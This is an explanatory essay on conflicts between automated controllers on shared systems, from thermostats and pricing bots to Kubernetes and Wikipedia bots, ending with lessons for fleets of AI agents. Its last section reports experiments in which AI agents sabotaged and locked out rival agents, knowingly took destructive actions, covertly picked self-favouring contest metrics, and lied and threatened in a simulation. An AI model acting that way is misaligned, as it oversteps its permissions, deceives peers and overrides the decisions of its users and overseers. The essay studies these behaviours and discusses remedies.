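# Conflicts between automated controllers on shared systems, and what they teach about fleets of AI agents

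## What controllers are and how they come into conflict

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures something, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to close the gap. Controllers hold rooms at a temperature, set prices in online shops, choose routes for internet traffic and disconnect overloaded power lines. Most work well alone. But different people build them at different times, and many end up acting on the same servers, networks, markets or grids, where together they can have effects that nobody designed. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul calls behaviour emergent when it is hard to predict from a system's components, and expects unwanted emergent behaviour to become more common as software grows larger and more interconnected.

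A new kind of participant is the agent, a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Several agents working in one environment at the same time make up a fleet, whether they serve one user or many. Agents, like controllers, act on shared state, which is anything that more than one of them can read and change, such as a file, a routing table or a budget.

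### The feedback loop

The standard example of a controller is a thermostat. *Controllers*, part of the manual for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across clusters of machines, also starts with this example. Someone sets a target of 20°C. The thermostat measures 18°C, two degrees below the target, and turns the heating on. It keeps measuring as the room warms, and turns the heating off at 20°C. Engineers call this a feedback loop because each action changes the next measurement. The thermostat responds the same way whether the room is cold because of an open window or a frosty night.

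Two such devices conflict if they share a room and the heater's target is 22°C while the cooler's is 20°C. At 21°C the room is below the heater's target and above the cooler's, so both run. If they are equally strong, the room stays between the two targets and both run indefinitely. If the heater is stronger, the room slowly warms to 22°C, where the heater switches on and off while the cooler runs constantly. Neither device is faulty, and each would pass a test on its own. Swapping the targets, so that the heater's is 20°C and the cooler's is 22°C, removes the conflict because neither device runs between those temperatures.

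*Revise terminology on CCL conflicts*, a draft from the mobile network standards body 3GPP, describes the same situation. One control loop must keep the load on a piece of equipment above 90% to make full use of it, while another must keep that load below 90% to avoid congestion.

Controllers can also misbehave without disagreeing, because of the delay between an action and its measured effect. In *Anatomy of Oscillation*, Beck describes a person who feels cold and turns the thermostat up, still feels cold and turns it up again, then feels too warm and turns it down too far in the same way. Repeated swings past the target are called oscillation.

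Swings die out or grow depending on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance. At a loop gain of 0.5, an error of one degree shrinks to half a degree after one trip and a quarter after two. At 1.2, the same error grows to more than six degrees after ten trips.

A strong response is harmless as long as it arrives in time to oppose the error. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, works out when it stops being harmless. If a correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the swing it should have cancelled, and if the loop gain at that rhythm has reached 1, the swing sustains itself. Take a system that needs a time τ to respond, and a controller that takes a reading once every interval T, where T is much shorter than τ. The largest gain the loop can bear is then about

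K ≈ π × τ / T

where K is the number of degrees of eventual heating that the controller orders for each degree of error. A room with a response time of an hour can bear a gain of about 190 if the controller reads the temperature every minute, and only about 19 if it reads every ten minutes.

Bechhoefer's example of a shower with one controller on the hot tap and one on the cold is more relevant to shared systems. A single simple loop of this type is stable at any gain, but two can be unstable together because each tap also disturbs what the other controller regulates. Suppose each tap affects its own measurement with a response time τ₁ and the other controller's measurement with a slightly shorter time τ₂. The pair becomes unstable above a gain of roughly 2τ / (τ₁ − τ₂), where τ is the average of the two times. With times of six and four seconds, the limit is 5. Bechhoefer admits that these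 timings are unrealistic for a shower and chose them to keep the algebra short. The result still matters because testing either controller alone would not reveal the limit.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices in a loop that anyone could see. A colleague of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes the pattern that emerged from checking the page every day. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

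One full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, which is the loop gain. If bordeebook's copy starts at $100, ten rounds go like this:

| Round | profnath's price (dollars) | bordeebook's price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.83 | 126.84 |
| 2 | 126.63 | 160.89 |
| 3 | 160.62 | 204.08 |
| 4 | 203.73 | 258.86 |
| 5 | 258.42 | 328.35 |
| 6 | 327.79 | 416.48 |
| 7 | 415.77 | 528.28 |
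| 8 | 527.38 | 670.08 |
| 9 | 668.94 | 849.95 |
| 10 | 848.51 | 1,078.11 |

At one round a day, the price would pass $23 million in 52 days. The actual price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked at it, and bordeebook's program applied its usual markup, which brought its price down to $134.97.

Each rule makes commercial sense. The seller profnath probably had a copy and aimed to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and charged more because it would have to buy one elsewhere after a sale, relying on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. These motives are conjecture, but the prices followed the multipliers exactly for a week. The only pair of prices that satisfies both rules is zero and zero. Because profnath's discount was so small, any markup by bordeebook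 above 0.17% would have sent prices upward. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb, but neither had one.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In mobile networks, a single manufacturer used to supply the control software and could resolve conflicts between its parts before delivery. Under the open standards known as O-RAN (open radio access network), an operator can buy small control programs called xApps from several vendors and run them side by side. Each xApp repeats its control loop every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the standards, classifies conflicts between xApps as direct, indirect or implicit.

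In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023) gives the example of one xApp assigning a phone to a cell right before another xApp assigns it to a different cell. The most recent action determines the state of the network, as *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) points out, so the result depends on timing, not on which assignment was better. The xApp that acted first may also misjudge the effect of its own decision, because it then measures the effect of the other xApp's decision. If one xApp keeps moving the phone away from a crowded cell and the other keeps moving it back because too many transfers fail, the phone "ping-pongs" between the cells, as the O-RAN Software Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) puts it.

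Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, provoked a direct conflict on real radio equipment with three Samsung phones. Two xApps, each running every ten seconds, divided a cell's capacity between a priority group of phones and an ordinary group. One always split it evenly, while the other gave the priority group a larger share as more phones joined it. With one phone in each group, both xApps assigned each group half, and the network ran steadily. When a third phone joined the priority group, the first xApp still assigned that group half the capacity, but the second assigned it seven twelfths, and download speeds began to swing. In the worst run, a single phone's speed varied by a factor of more than two.

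The team resolved the conflict with a rule that always discarded the even-split program's setting when the two clashed. Over ten runs with the rule and ten without, the rule cut the standard deviation of download speed by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second, while the average speed rose only from 14.2 to 15.1. The team wrote both xApps to conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial ones do. It does show that two programs can run without conflict in every test with two phones, yet conflict when a third connects.

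Indirect conflicts are harder to find, because the programs set different parameters that influence the same result. For example, one xApp changes an antenna's tilt while another changes the cell individual offset, a bias that makes phones favour one cell over its neighbour. Both changes shift the boundary at which phones switch cells, but checking whether the two programs write to the same setting would not reveal the conflict.

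An implicit conflict comes from a dependency that nobody modelled. In an example from *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), an energy-saving xApp and a load-balancing xApp together leave relocated phones with weak signals and failed transfers. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) defines direct, indirect and implicit conflicts using lists of the parameters each xApp sets and the parameters known to influence each performance measure. A conflict is direct if two xApps set the same parameter. It is indirect if a measure that one xApp manages depends on a listed parameter that only other xApps set. It is implicit if the measure changes in response to a parameter missing from the measure's list, and it becomes indirect once engineers add that parameter.

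So "implicit" describes what the operator knows at least as much as it describes the network, which may be why the literature uses the word loosely. Wadud and colleagues complain that other papers call plainly indirect conflicts implicit. Their own detector classified simulated conflicts in about half a millisecond without an error. This was an easy test, because the simulation used the same lists as the detector, and the detector labels as implicit any conflict that its other tests don't identify.

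### Why the combined effect goes wrong

The O-RAN classes describe where controllers interact, but not why the interaction causes problems. A fix for one cause may not work for another. For example, Sultana and colleagues' precedence rule resolves conflicts between controllers with different targets, but it would not stop a controller from oscillating because of delay.

Four more causes recur in real incidents. First, each party's preferences can be reasonable, but if no arrangement satisfies all of them at once, the parties keep changing their choices forever. Second, a controller can act on a value that was correct when read but has since changed (a stale read). Third, a device that disconnects to protect its own equipment passes its load to its neighbours, which may then disconnect too. Fourth, many controllers can react identically to one signal, so that a response of the right size for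 one is far too large when all of them make it. In several of these cases, every controller has the same goal.

### How an agent differs from a controller

Like a controller, an AI agent observes, compares and acts. The two kinds of system have also begun to merge. *xTRUCE* (2026), for example, concerns a form of O-RAN in which language models drive the xApps. All the causes of conflict above can therefore affect agents, though not always in the same proportions.

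An AI agent's feedback loop has a long built-in delay between measuring and acting. According to *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tool call executes in milliseconds, but the reasoning around it takes seconds to minutes, during which other agents may change the environment several times. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a whole task can run for hours or even days.

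Agents also read far more than they change. A Kubernetes controller tracks particular types of object, and labels on those objects keep it from deleting what another controller has made. An agent may search an entire code repository or list everything in a cluster, and each result stays in its context, the running text from which the model works. A thermostat replaces its reading at every cycle, but an agent keeps using the old value until it reads again or is notified of a change. Lyu and colleagues recorded a run in which one agent repaired services that had a faulty software image while another prepared a trial release of one of those services. The agents never wrote to the same object, and both reported success, but the trial release ended up using the faulty image.

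A controller might have corrected that mistake on its next pass. According to the Kubernetes manual, a cluster may never reach a stable state, but this is acceptable as long as the controllers keep running and making useful changes. Agents, however, stop when they finish their task, so their mistakes stay in place.

An agent also doesn't always respond to the same input in the same way. Yang and colleagues list imperfect adherence to specifications among the traits that set agents apart from ordinary software. When Lyu and colleagues notified agents of a conflicting change, those running on a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, misjudged in 5% of trials whether the change affected them. Eisen could predict the next day's price from two multipliers he read off a web page, but an agent has no such constant, so engineers have to estimate a fleet's loop gain from repeated runs.

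The booksellers' programs could communicate only through their prices, whereas agents can send each other messages explaining what they are about to do. This is an advantage, but Yang and colleagues point out that a mailbox others can write to is itself shared state. For example, if one agent broadcasts a plan and a second sends a correction, a third may already have started on the original plan.

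Finally, the agents in a fleet may all be copies of one model. Lyu and colleagues mention a product, Kimi Agent Swarm, that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single job. Copies of a model behave slightly differently from run to run, but they share the same tendencies, so many of them may respond to the same full queue or error message in the same way at once.

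## Controllers that set the same thing to different values

### An eviction loop in Kubernetes

Controllers in a Kubernetes cluster can work against each other like a heater and cooler with crossed targets. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) collects sixteen Kubernetes failures from public reports, conference talks and the official documentation. In the failure labelled C8, three controllers stopped and restarted the same programs in an endless loop.

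Kubernetes runs programs in pods, the smallest units it can start and stop. The deployment controller maintains the number of pods the user has set. The scheduler chooses a machine for each new pod and doesn't move the pod afterwards. The optional descheduler evicts pods whose placement breaks the rules.

The user in C8 had five machines and wanted to run ten pods. One rule said that the number of pods on any two machines could differ by at most one. Another set the same limit on the difference between two classes of machine, "on-demand" and "spot" (cheaper machines that the cloud provider can take back at short notice). A third made the scheduler favour on-demand machines.

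These rules can't all hold. Ten pods on five machines differ by at most one only if every machine has exactly two. But five machines can't form two equal classes, so the larger class then has at least two pods more than the smaller. The scheduler could live with this because the user had marked the spreading rules as soft, meaning that it should place a pod even where it has to break them. The descheduler's configuration treated the same rules as strict. The loop then ran as follows:

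1. The scheduler places all ten pods and breaks a soft rule in doing so.
2. The descheduler detects the breach and evicts pods.
3. The deployment controller counts fewer than ten pods and creates replacements.
4. The scheduler applies the same rules to the same machines and puts the replacements where the evicted pods were, which returns the cluster to step 2.

All three controllers did what their settings required. The scheduler and descheduler had the same spreading rules and differed only in how strictly they applied them. Liu and colleagues point out that Kubernetes controllers share the cluster's state but have no common goal for the cluster as a whole.

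Kivi, the tool that gives the paper its name, searches for such loops before a user deploys anything. It models each controller as a process and tries every order in which the processes could act, first on a tiny cluster and then on larger ones. It reproduced C8 with three machines and six pods, and none of the other failures it tested needed a larger cluster. One eviction loop needed only one machine and one pod, because one setting assigned the pod to a machine that another setting barred it from. Most checks finished within 100 seconds. The method can't prove that a large cluster is safe, because it stops at a size beyond which the team considers new violations unlikely. Still, these results suggest that a small test cluster can expose this kind of conflict if it runs all the controllers together with their real settings.

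### Two outages

Anyone watching the pods can see the loop in C8, but a conflict can also stay hidden until one of the controllers next acts. Datadog, a company that monitors other firms' software, discovered such a conflict on 8 March 2023.

Every Linux server has a list of rules that determine where network traffic goes. Two programs wrote to that list on Datadog's servers: systemd-networkd, which is part of the operating system, and Cilium, which connects pods to the network. In *2023-03-08 incident*, Bernaille (2023) traces the conflict to December 2020, when a change to systemd-networkd made it delete all unrecognised routing rules whenever it starts. Five months later the developers added an option to turn this off, but deletion remained the default.

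Datadog began moving its production servers to an Ubuntu release with this behaviour in November 2022, and nothing went wrong for almost four months. When a server boots, systemd-networkd starts before Cilium has written any rules, so it has nothing to delete. The conflict occurs only when systemd-networkd restarts on a server that is already running, and Lê-Quôc (2023), in *2023-03-08 Incident*, says that no obvious test reproduces that sequence. Then Datadog's servers automatically installed a security update between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC, which restarted systemd-networkd.

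The most damaging deletion removed the rule that identifies traffic addressed to the server itself. Cilium had replaced the original, at the top of the list, with a copy further down. When systemd-networkd deleted the copy, servers were left without the rule and sent their own incoming traffic back out to the network. More than 60% of Datadog's machines went offline, across five regions and three cloud providers. Datadog normally changes one region at a time, but the automatic updates bypassed that process. Datadog took about 27 hours to get all services running again.

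On Amazon's cloud, another controller then added to the damage. Amazon's software terminated and replaced servers that didn't respond to its health checks, including about 60% of the servers in one region within two hours. This destroyed any data on their local disks. Google's and Microsoft's clouds left the disconnected servers running, so Datadog's engineers could restart them with their data intact.

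Datadog turned off the automatic updates and configured systemd-networkd not to change the routing table when it restarts. The second change removes the conflict itself, because systemd-networkd no longer deletes what Cilium has written there.

Reddit's outage on 11 August 2016 began with a conflict between the company's engineers and its autoscaler, a program that added and removed servers as traffic changed and replaced any that seemed to have died. Each server showed that it was alive by registering itself in a ZooKeeper cluster, a small shared database. Williams describes in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture* how the engineers set out to move that database to a new network. They stopped the autoscaler so that it wouldn't interfere, and began pointing servers to the new database.

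They were about a third of the way through when Puppet, a program that restores each server's configured settings every half hour, found the autoscaler stopped and restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old database, which no longer listed the migrated servers, so it terminated about a third of Reddit's servers. These included caches, which keep frequently requested data in memory. The replacement caches started empty, so requests they would normally have answered overwhelmed the databases behind them. The Register (2016) reported that the site was down for over an hour and took three hours to run normally again. It also reported that the software had switched ZooKeeper back on, but Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, says the software restarted the autoscaler instead.

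The engineers had stopped the autoscaler but left Puppet's target for it as "running", so Puppet restarted it. Williams's lessons are mainly about limiting the damage. Reddit's next autoscaler would not act on a large share of the servers at once. An exit command at the top of the old autoscaler's script would also have made Puppet's restart harmless.

### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

When an incident takes down a whole company, people notice within minutes, but such incidents don't show how common milder conflicts are. Wikipedia makes it possible to count them because it keeps every version of every page, and many of its editors are bots, programs that make routine changes. When one bot restores a page to the version before another bot's edit, the page's history records a revert.

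*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) analysed reverts in thirteen language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while a human reverted other humans about three times. However, bots edited far more than people did, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Bots also tended to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. The team called these exchanges sterile "fights" and blamed the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013, and the team believed this had ended the conflict.

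Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed the word "fights". They open with Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia in March 2013. A new central database had made the old links redundant, and a committee of Wikipedians had approved Addbot's plan to remove them, so the reverts were not the conflict they appear to be.

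In a smaller example from February 2009, an editor changed the spacing around the dash in the title of an article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then updated an older page that forwarded readers to the article. Seven months later another editor changed the title back, and another bot, DarknessBot, updated the forwarding page again. DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert of Xqbot's, but the two bots were running identical code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the two editors who had renamed the article.

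Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2016. Of the 561,936 reverts in articles, 93.9% were not followed by a revert in return on the same page, and half came at least 62 days after the original edit. Updates to redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of these. They estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts in articles were real conflict, with an upper limit of 4%.

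The real conflicts between Wikipedia bots resemble those in data centres. Mathbot wrote links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references that it should have repaired. AnomieBOT put them back, and the two made 396 reverts on fifteen pages. RussBot and Cydebot moved pages back and forth between two categories. Much as Reddit's engineers forgot about Puppet, an administrator had given one of these bots a new instruction and forgotten to update the page that guided the other.

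The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they measured different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on the same page. Two bots that tidy up after human editors will sometimes undo each other's old work on different pages, which counts as an exchange under the first method but as isolated edits under the second. The later dataset also includes the mass removal of links in 2013, which added many one-way reverts, so its low rate of conflict may not apply to the earlier decade.

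A count of reverts shows how often one program's output replaced another's, but not whether anyone wanted both outputs. It also misses conflicts in which neither program restores an exact earlier version. Quick, repeated reversals of the same item are much better evidence of conflict, and a program can watch for them. Popescu-Vifor, Murturi and colleagues (2025), in *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum*, built a monitor for Kubernetes that flags a conflict when it has to reapply the same setting several times in a row. Their only reported test triggered no conflicts, so it doesn't show how well the monitor detects them.

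### Sharing a target by giving way

Power engineers solved this problem long before software bots existed. All the generators on a grid turn in step, so they share one frequency, 50 Hz in Europe. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Each generator has a governor, a controller that opens the turbine's valve when the frequency is too low and closes it when it is too high.

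Suppose generator A can produce 100 megawatts and generator B 200, customers need 150, and both governors are set to hold the frequency at exactly 50 Hz. If B's sensor reads 0.01 Hz too low, B keeps opening its valve when the true frequency is 50 Hz. That raises the frequency, so A closes its valve, and this continues until A produces nothing and B carries all 150 megawatts. Perfect sensors wouldn't fully solve the problem, because any split that adds up to 150 megawatts keeps the frequency at 50 Hz, and nothing determines which split the governors settle on.

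The remedy, droop control, lets each governor's target fall a little as its generator works harder. Let both governors follow the rule

f = 51 − 2 × (P / P_max)

where f is the frequency in hertz, P the generator's output and P_max its maximum output. An idle generator aims for 51 Hz, one at half power for 50 Hz and one at full power for 49 Hz. Since both experience the same frequency, they must both run at the same fraction of their maximum:

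| Customers' demand (MW) | Frequency (Hz) | Generator A (MW) | Generator B (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50.0 | 50 | 100 |
| 180 | 49.8 | 60 | 120 |
| 210 | 49.6 | 70 | 140 |

When demand rises from 150 to 180 megawatts, A adds 10 and B adds 20, in proportion to their size and without exchanging a message. Both can read the grid's load from its frequency. The faulty sensor now has little effect, moving B from 100 to about 100.3 megawatts and A from 50 to about 49.7 at a demand of 150.

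The drawback is that the frequency no longer stays at 50 Hz. A slower controller corrects this by shifting both lines. At a demand of 180 megawatts, raising the idle target from 51 to 51.2 Hz brings the frequency back to 50 Hz without changing how the work is divided.

This works only if both governors follow the droop rule. If A followed it while B held exactly 50 Hz, B would absorb every change in demand until it reached a limit. The Kubernetes loop had a similar imbalance, since the scheduler allowed an imperfect spread and the descheduler didn't. Droop also needs a quantity that the controllers can divide and a signal that all of them can read. Two generators can split a 150-megawatt load, but controllers can't split Cilium's routing rule, which is either in the table or missing.

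### One owner for each field

Where controllers can't divide a setting, engineers can assign it to one of them. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) lists seven kinds of program that can write to a single Kubernetes object, and discusses which of them owns a field that several might set. Kubernetes has an optional mechanism for this called server-side apply, which records inside each object which programs own its fields.

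As Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains, a program sends the server its name and only the fields whose values matter to it. The program becomes the owner of any field that has none. If another program already owns a field and the values match, the two share ownership. If the values differ, the server refuses the request and reports a conflict. The program can then force its value through and become sole owner, drop the field from its request, or adopt the existing value and share ownership. Programs that set different fields don't conflict. Strimzi (2026), a project that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, gives an example in which its own controller owns one annotation on an object and a second program adds another.

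Handing a field from a person to a controller takes some care. Suppose a user's configuration file has a line asking for three pods, and the user then turns on an autoscaler that can choose any number from one to ten. If the line stays in the file, the user and the autoscaler will conflict over the number. If the user deletes the line before the autoscaler has written its own number, the field has no owner and the server resets it to the default of one pod. The simple solution is to keep the line until the server reports a conflict, which shows that the autoscaler has taken over. A user who doesn't want to wait can create a temporary owner that holds the number at three, and Kubernetes removes that owner as soon as the autoscaler changes the value.

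This protection is limited. The server refuses only requests made through server-side apply, and an ordinary update always succeeds and takes over the field. The manual also strongly recommends that controllers always force their values on objects they own and manage, because a controller may have no way to resolve a conflict. Two controllers that both followed this advice on one field would overwrite each other as before, except that the record would show the owner changing each time. People can also override too much. According to a post published by Kubernetes (2022), the standard command-line tool can force either every contested field or none, although the underlying interface allows a choice for each one. If two AI agents have contradictory tasks, ownership determines whose value stands, regardless of whose task was right.

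Ownership also works only if someone can list the shared fields in advance. This would have been easy at Reddit, where the only field to list was whether the autoscaler ran, and its owner would have been either Puppet or the engineers. At Datadog, it would have required someone who knew that an operating-system service and a networking program both edited the routing rules, and what each did when it started.

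Field ownership would not have blocked any writes in the Kubernetes loop, because no two of the controllers write to the same field. The descheduler deletes pods, the deployment controller creates new ones, and the scheduler assigns each new pod to a machine. They conflict over how evenly the pods are spread, which is a property of the whole cluster that no single object stores. In O-RAN's terms, field ownership handles direct conflicts but not indirect ones, such as the one between antenna tilt and cell offset.

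Listing the writes of an AI agent with command-line access is even harder, because the agent can change almost anything its permissions allow and may decide what to change only while it works. Even a complete list of writes would leave out what agents read, so giving each agent a separate area to write to would not have saved the trial release that Lyu and colleagues recorded.

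## Language-model agents given incompatible instructions

Two people can give their agents contradictory tasks without either task mentioning the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately set up such a contradiction and observed the agents for four hours in an experiment reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

### Three migrations of one program

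Each run used three agents, all copies of the same Claude model. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent had to rewrite it in Go, another in Rust and another in TypeScript. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

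With every model, the agents soon discovered each other, assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and turned to sabotage. They shut down each other's programs and disabled each other's access while protecting their own work. Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to carry on, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way out, such as standing down. The remaining runs were still unresolved when the four hours were up.

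The table shows the outcomes by model. The percentages for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, come from *When Agents Fight* (2026), a commentary on the experiment by Hyrax, a company that sells code-review software.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 61% by force; many others never settled |
| Opus 4.6 | 60% by force; many others never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
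| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force first and then by truce |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, some of them after one agent had already won by force |

For Mythos 5, 98% means that all but two or three of the 120 runs ended in agreement, but it is little evidence of how well the model avoids conflict. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says that models of this class often locked others out before they resolved the conflict productively. Such a run counts as a truce, even though two of the three agents could not work at all for part of it.

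Earlier tests of the model on its own had found similar behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Mythos 5 two months earlier, reported that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In some cases the model had interpreted its permissions too generously. In others, measurements of its internal activity indicated that it recognised an action as a transgression while carrying it out. The latter cases fit the runs in which an agent locked out its rivals and later made amends.

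### What a conventional controller could not have done

Wikipedia bots that reverted each other's edits did not escalate, however many times it happened. Controllers like these have a fixed set of responses and do not consider who is undoing their work.

An agent looks for an explanation when its work fails. In Anthropic's runs, agents wrongly suspected sabotage by rivals that were only following their own users' instructions. That suspicion gave them a reason to defend themselves instead of just repairing the server. Within a few moves, one agent had defended itself by shutting down another's programs, which gave the other real evidence of sabotage and a reason to retaliate.

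Each agent could respond with a new, more severe kind of action and find respectable reasons for it. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' administrator rights and judged that this would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues. It then weighed that harm against an endless series of rival deployments that would make the service unusable, a comparison that can make a lockout seem responsible to an agent that has already ruled out stopping.

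The agents' ability to reason about their rivals also made the truces possible. In the runs that ended well, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They wrote apologies and explanations in text files and in commit messages, the notes attached to each code change. They removed their sabotage, described the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

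Whether an agent can mean an apology makes little practical difference here, because the agent used the message to tell the others why the attacks had happened and that they were over. A Wikipedia bot could not have told another bot this by editing a page.

Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to achieve, and so kept escalating to carry out their own instructions. It also found that models with greater abilities in other areas weren't always better at reaching a settlement. A more capable model may understand the other agents better, but it can also lock them out faster.

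### A fair contest with a likely winner

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a performance contest. They tested the backend in each language and agreed that the winner would take over the code. The Rust agent expected to win before it proposed the contest. In its private reasoning, it looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust, and it reminded itself not to appear to be picking a metric to suit itself. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and gave up the tasks their users had set.

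*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog essay on the experiment, objects that the truce succeeded while two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. If only one version of the backend can be in service, at least two requests had to fail however the conflict ended. The stronger part of the objection concerns who decided which requests would fail, and by what measure.

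Suppose the Go user wanted a language that compiles quickly, and the TypeScript user wanted one that the company's web developers already knew. Both are sensible reasons, but a test of how fast the finished program runs measures neither compilation speed nor familiarity. Each agent could have proposed an honest, measurable contest that its own language was likely to win. The choice of measure therefore largely decided the language, and the agents made that choice without asking the users.

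If a truce instead has all three agents stand down and ask a person, no user gets a new backend that afternoon, but all three users can still argue for the language they want. Anthropic's truce category includes both kinds of ending, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often the decision went back to people. The essay proposes that someone outside the group of agents should decide whether a task is complete. With such a check, the Go agent could still have lost the contest, but its concession would not have closed its user's request.

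It is unclear how willing an agent should be to concede, a problem that Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, raises in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing. OpenAI believes that training models to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Deferring to the group would help in a dispute over a backend but would do harm when the group has a bad plan.

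Training in the opposite direction has also caused problems. According to Anderson, Anthropic once trained Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents, and the model then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training specific to business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8.

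### How far the result extends

If the 120 runs were independent, they place Mythos 5's truce rate in this setting between about 94% and 99.5%. The larger uncertainty is how much the setting resembles ordinary work.

Anthropic chose tasks that could not all succeed. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, which made it easier for them to lock each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* likens the experiment to a stress test, because these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, and warns against treating 98% as an estimate for real deployments. That seems right for the percentages, since the researchers guaranteed that a conflict would begin, but the experiment can still show how one develops.

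Anthropic says behaviour it observed in deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe the case. One colleague could easily ask an agent to cut the cloud bill while another asks for more spare capacity, though three colleagues are unlikely to order different rewrites of one backend on the same day. Anderson expects that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller mistakes in their instructions will start conflicts, even where everyone is supposed to be cooperating.

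All three agents in each run were copies of one model. This could have helped them, since each could guess how the others would respond to an apology or a proposed contest. It could equally have made things worse, because copies that share the same suspicion may escalate together. The experiment can't separate these effects or show what would happen if a Mythos 5 agent met a Sonnet 4.6 agent. The Mythos 5 agent might propose a truce that the Sonnet 4.6 agent ignores, or might lock the other agent out before it can respond.

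### Remedies

Anthropic reports a comparison between models, so the only remedy it tested was switching models. With the switch, outcomes went from most runs ending by force to almost all ending in a truce. But agents running Mythos 5 still fight first, and an operator may later find that the outcome of a fight determined which users' requests were dropped. The experiment also gives some support to four other measures that it did not test.

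One possible remedy is to tell the agents about each other before they start. They discovered each other during the runs, but that alone didn't help because they took their rivals for saboteurs. They reached truces after they understood what the others were trying to do. This suggests that a warning should describe the other agents' tasks as well as mention their presence. Anthropic could easily test this by repeating the same 120 runs with two extra sentences in each prompt. If the agents still fought, the operator would know that ignorance hadn't caused it.

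Narrower permissions would more directly address conflicts that one agent ends by force, since an agent that can't change another's access can't lock it out. Most of the security specialists consulted for TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* favour this approach. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security recommends giving agents only the permissions a task requires, with human approval for sensitive actions. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company Token, wants each agent to have its own identity and no power to disable another's or expand its own permissions. These principles are established for human staff and ordinary software, but the specialists report no trial with agents.

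Restricting the agents' permissions would limit the damage but not resolve the conflict. Three agents that can only deploy a backend can still replace one another's versions indefinitely, much as the Kubernetes controllers kept moving the same pods. The Mythos Preview agent considered a lockout to avoid such a loop. The operator could allow only one agent to deploy, as Kubernetes gives a field one owner, but would then have to choose which agent.

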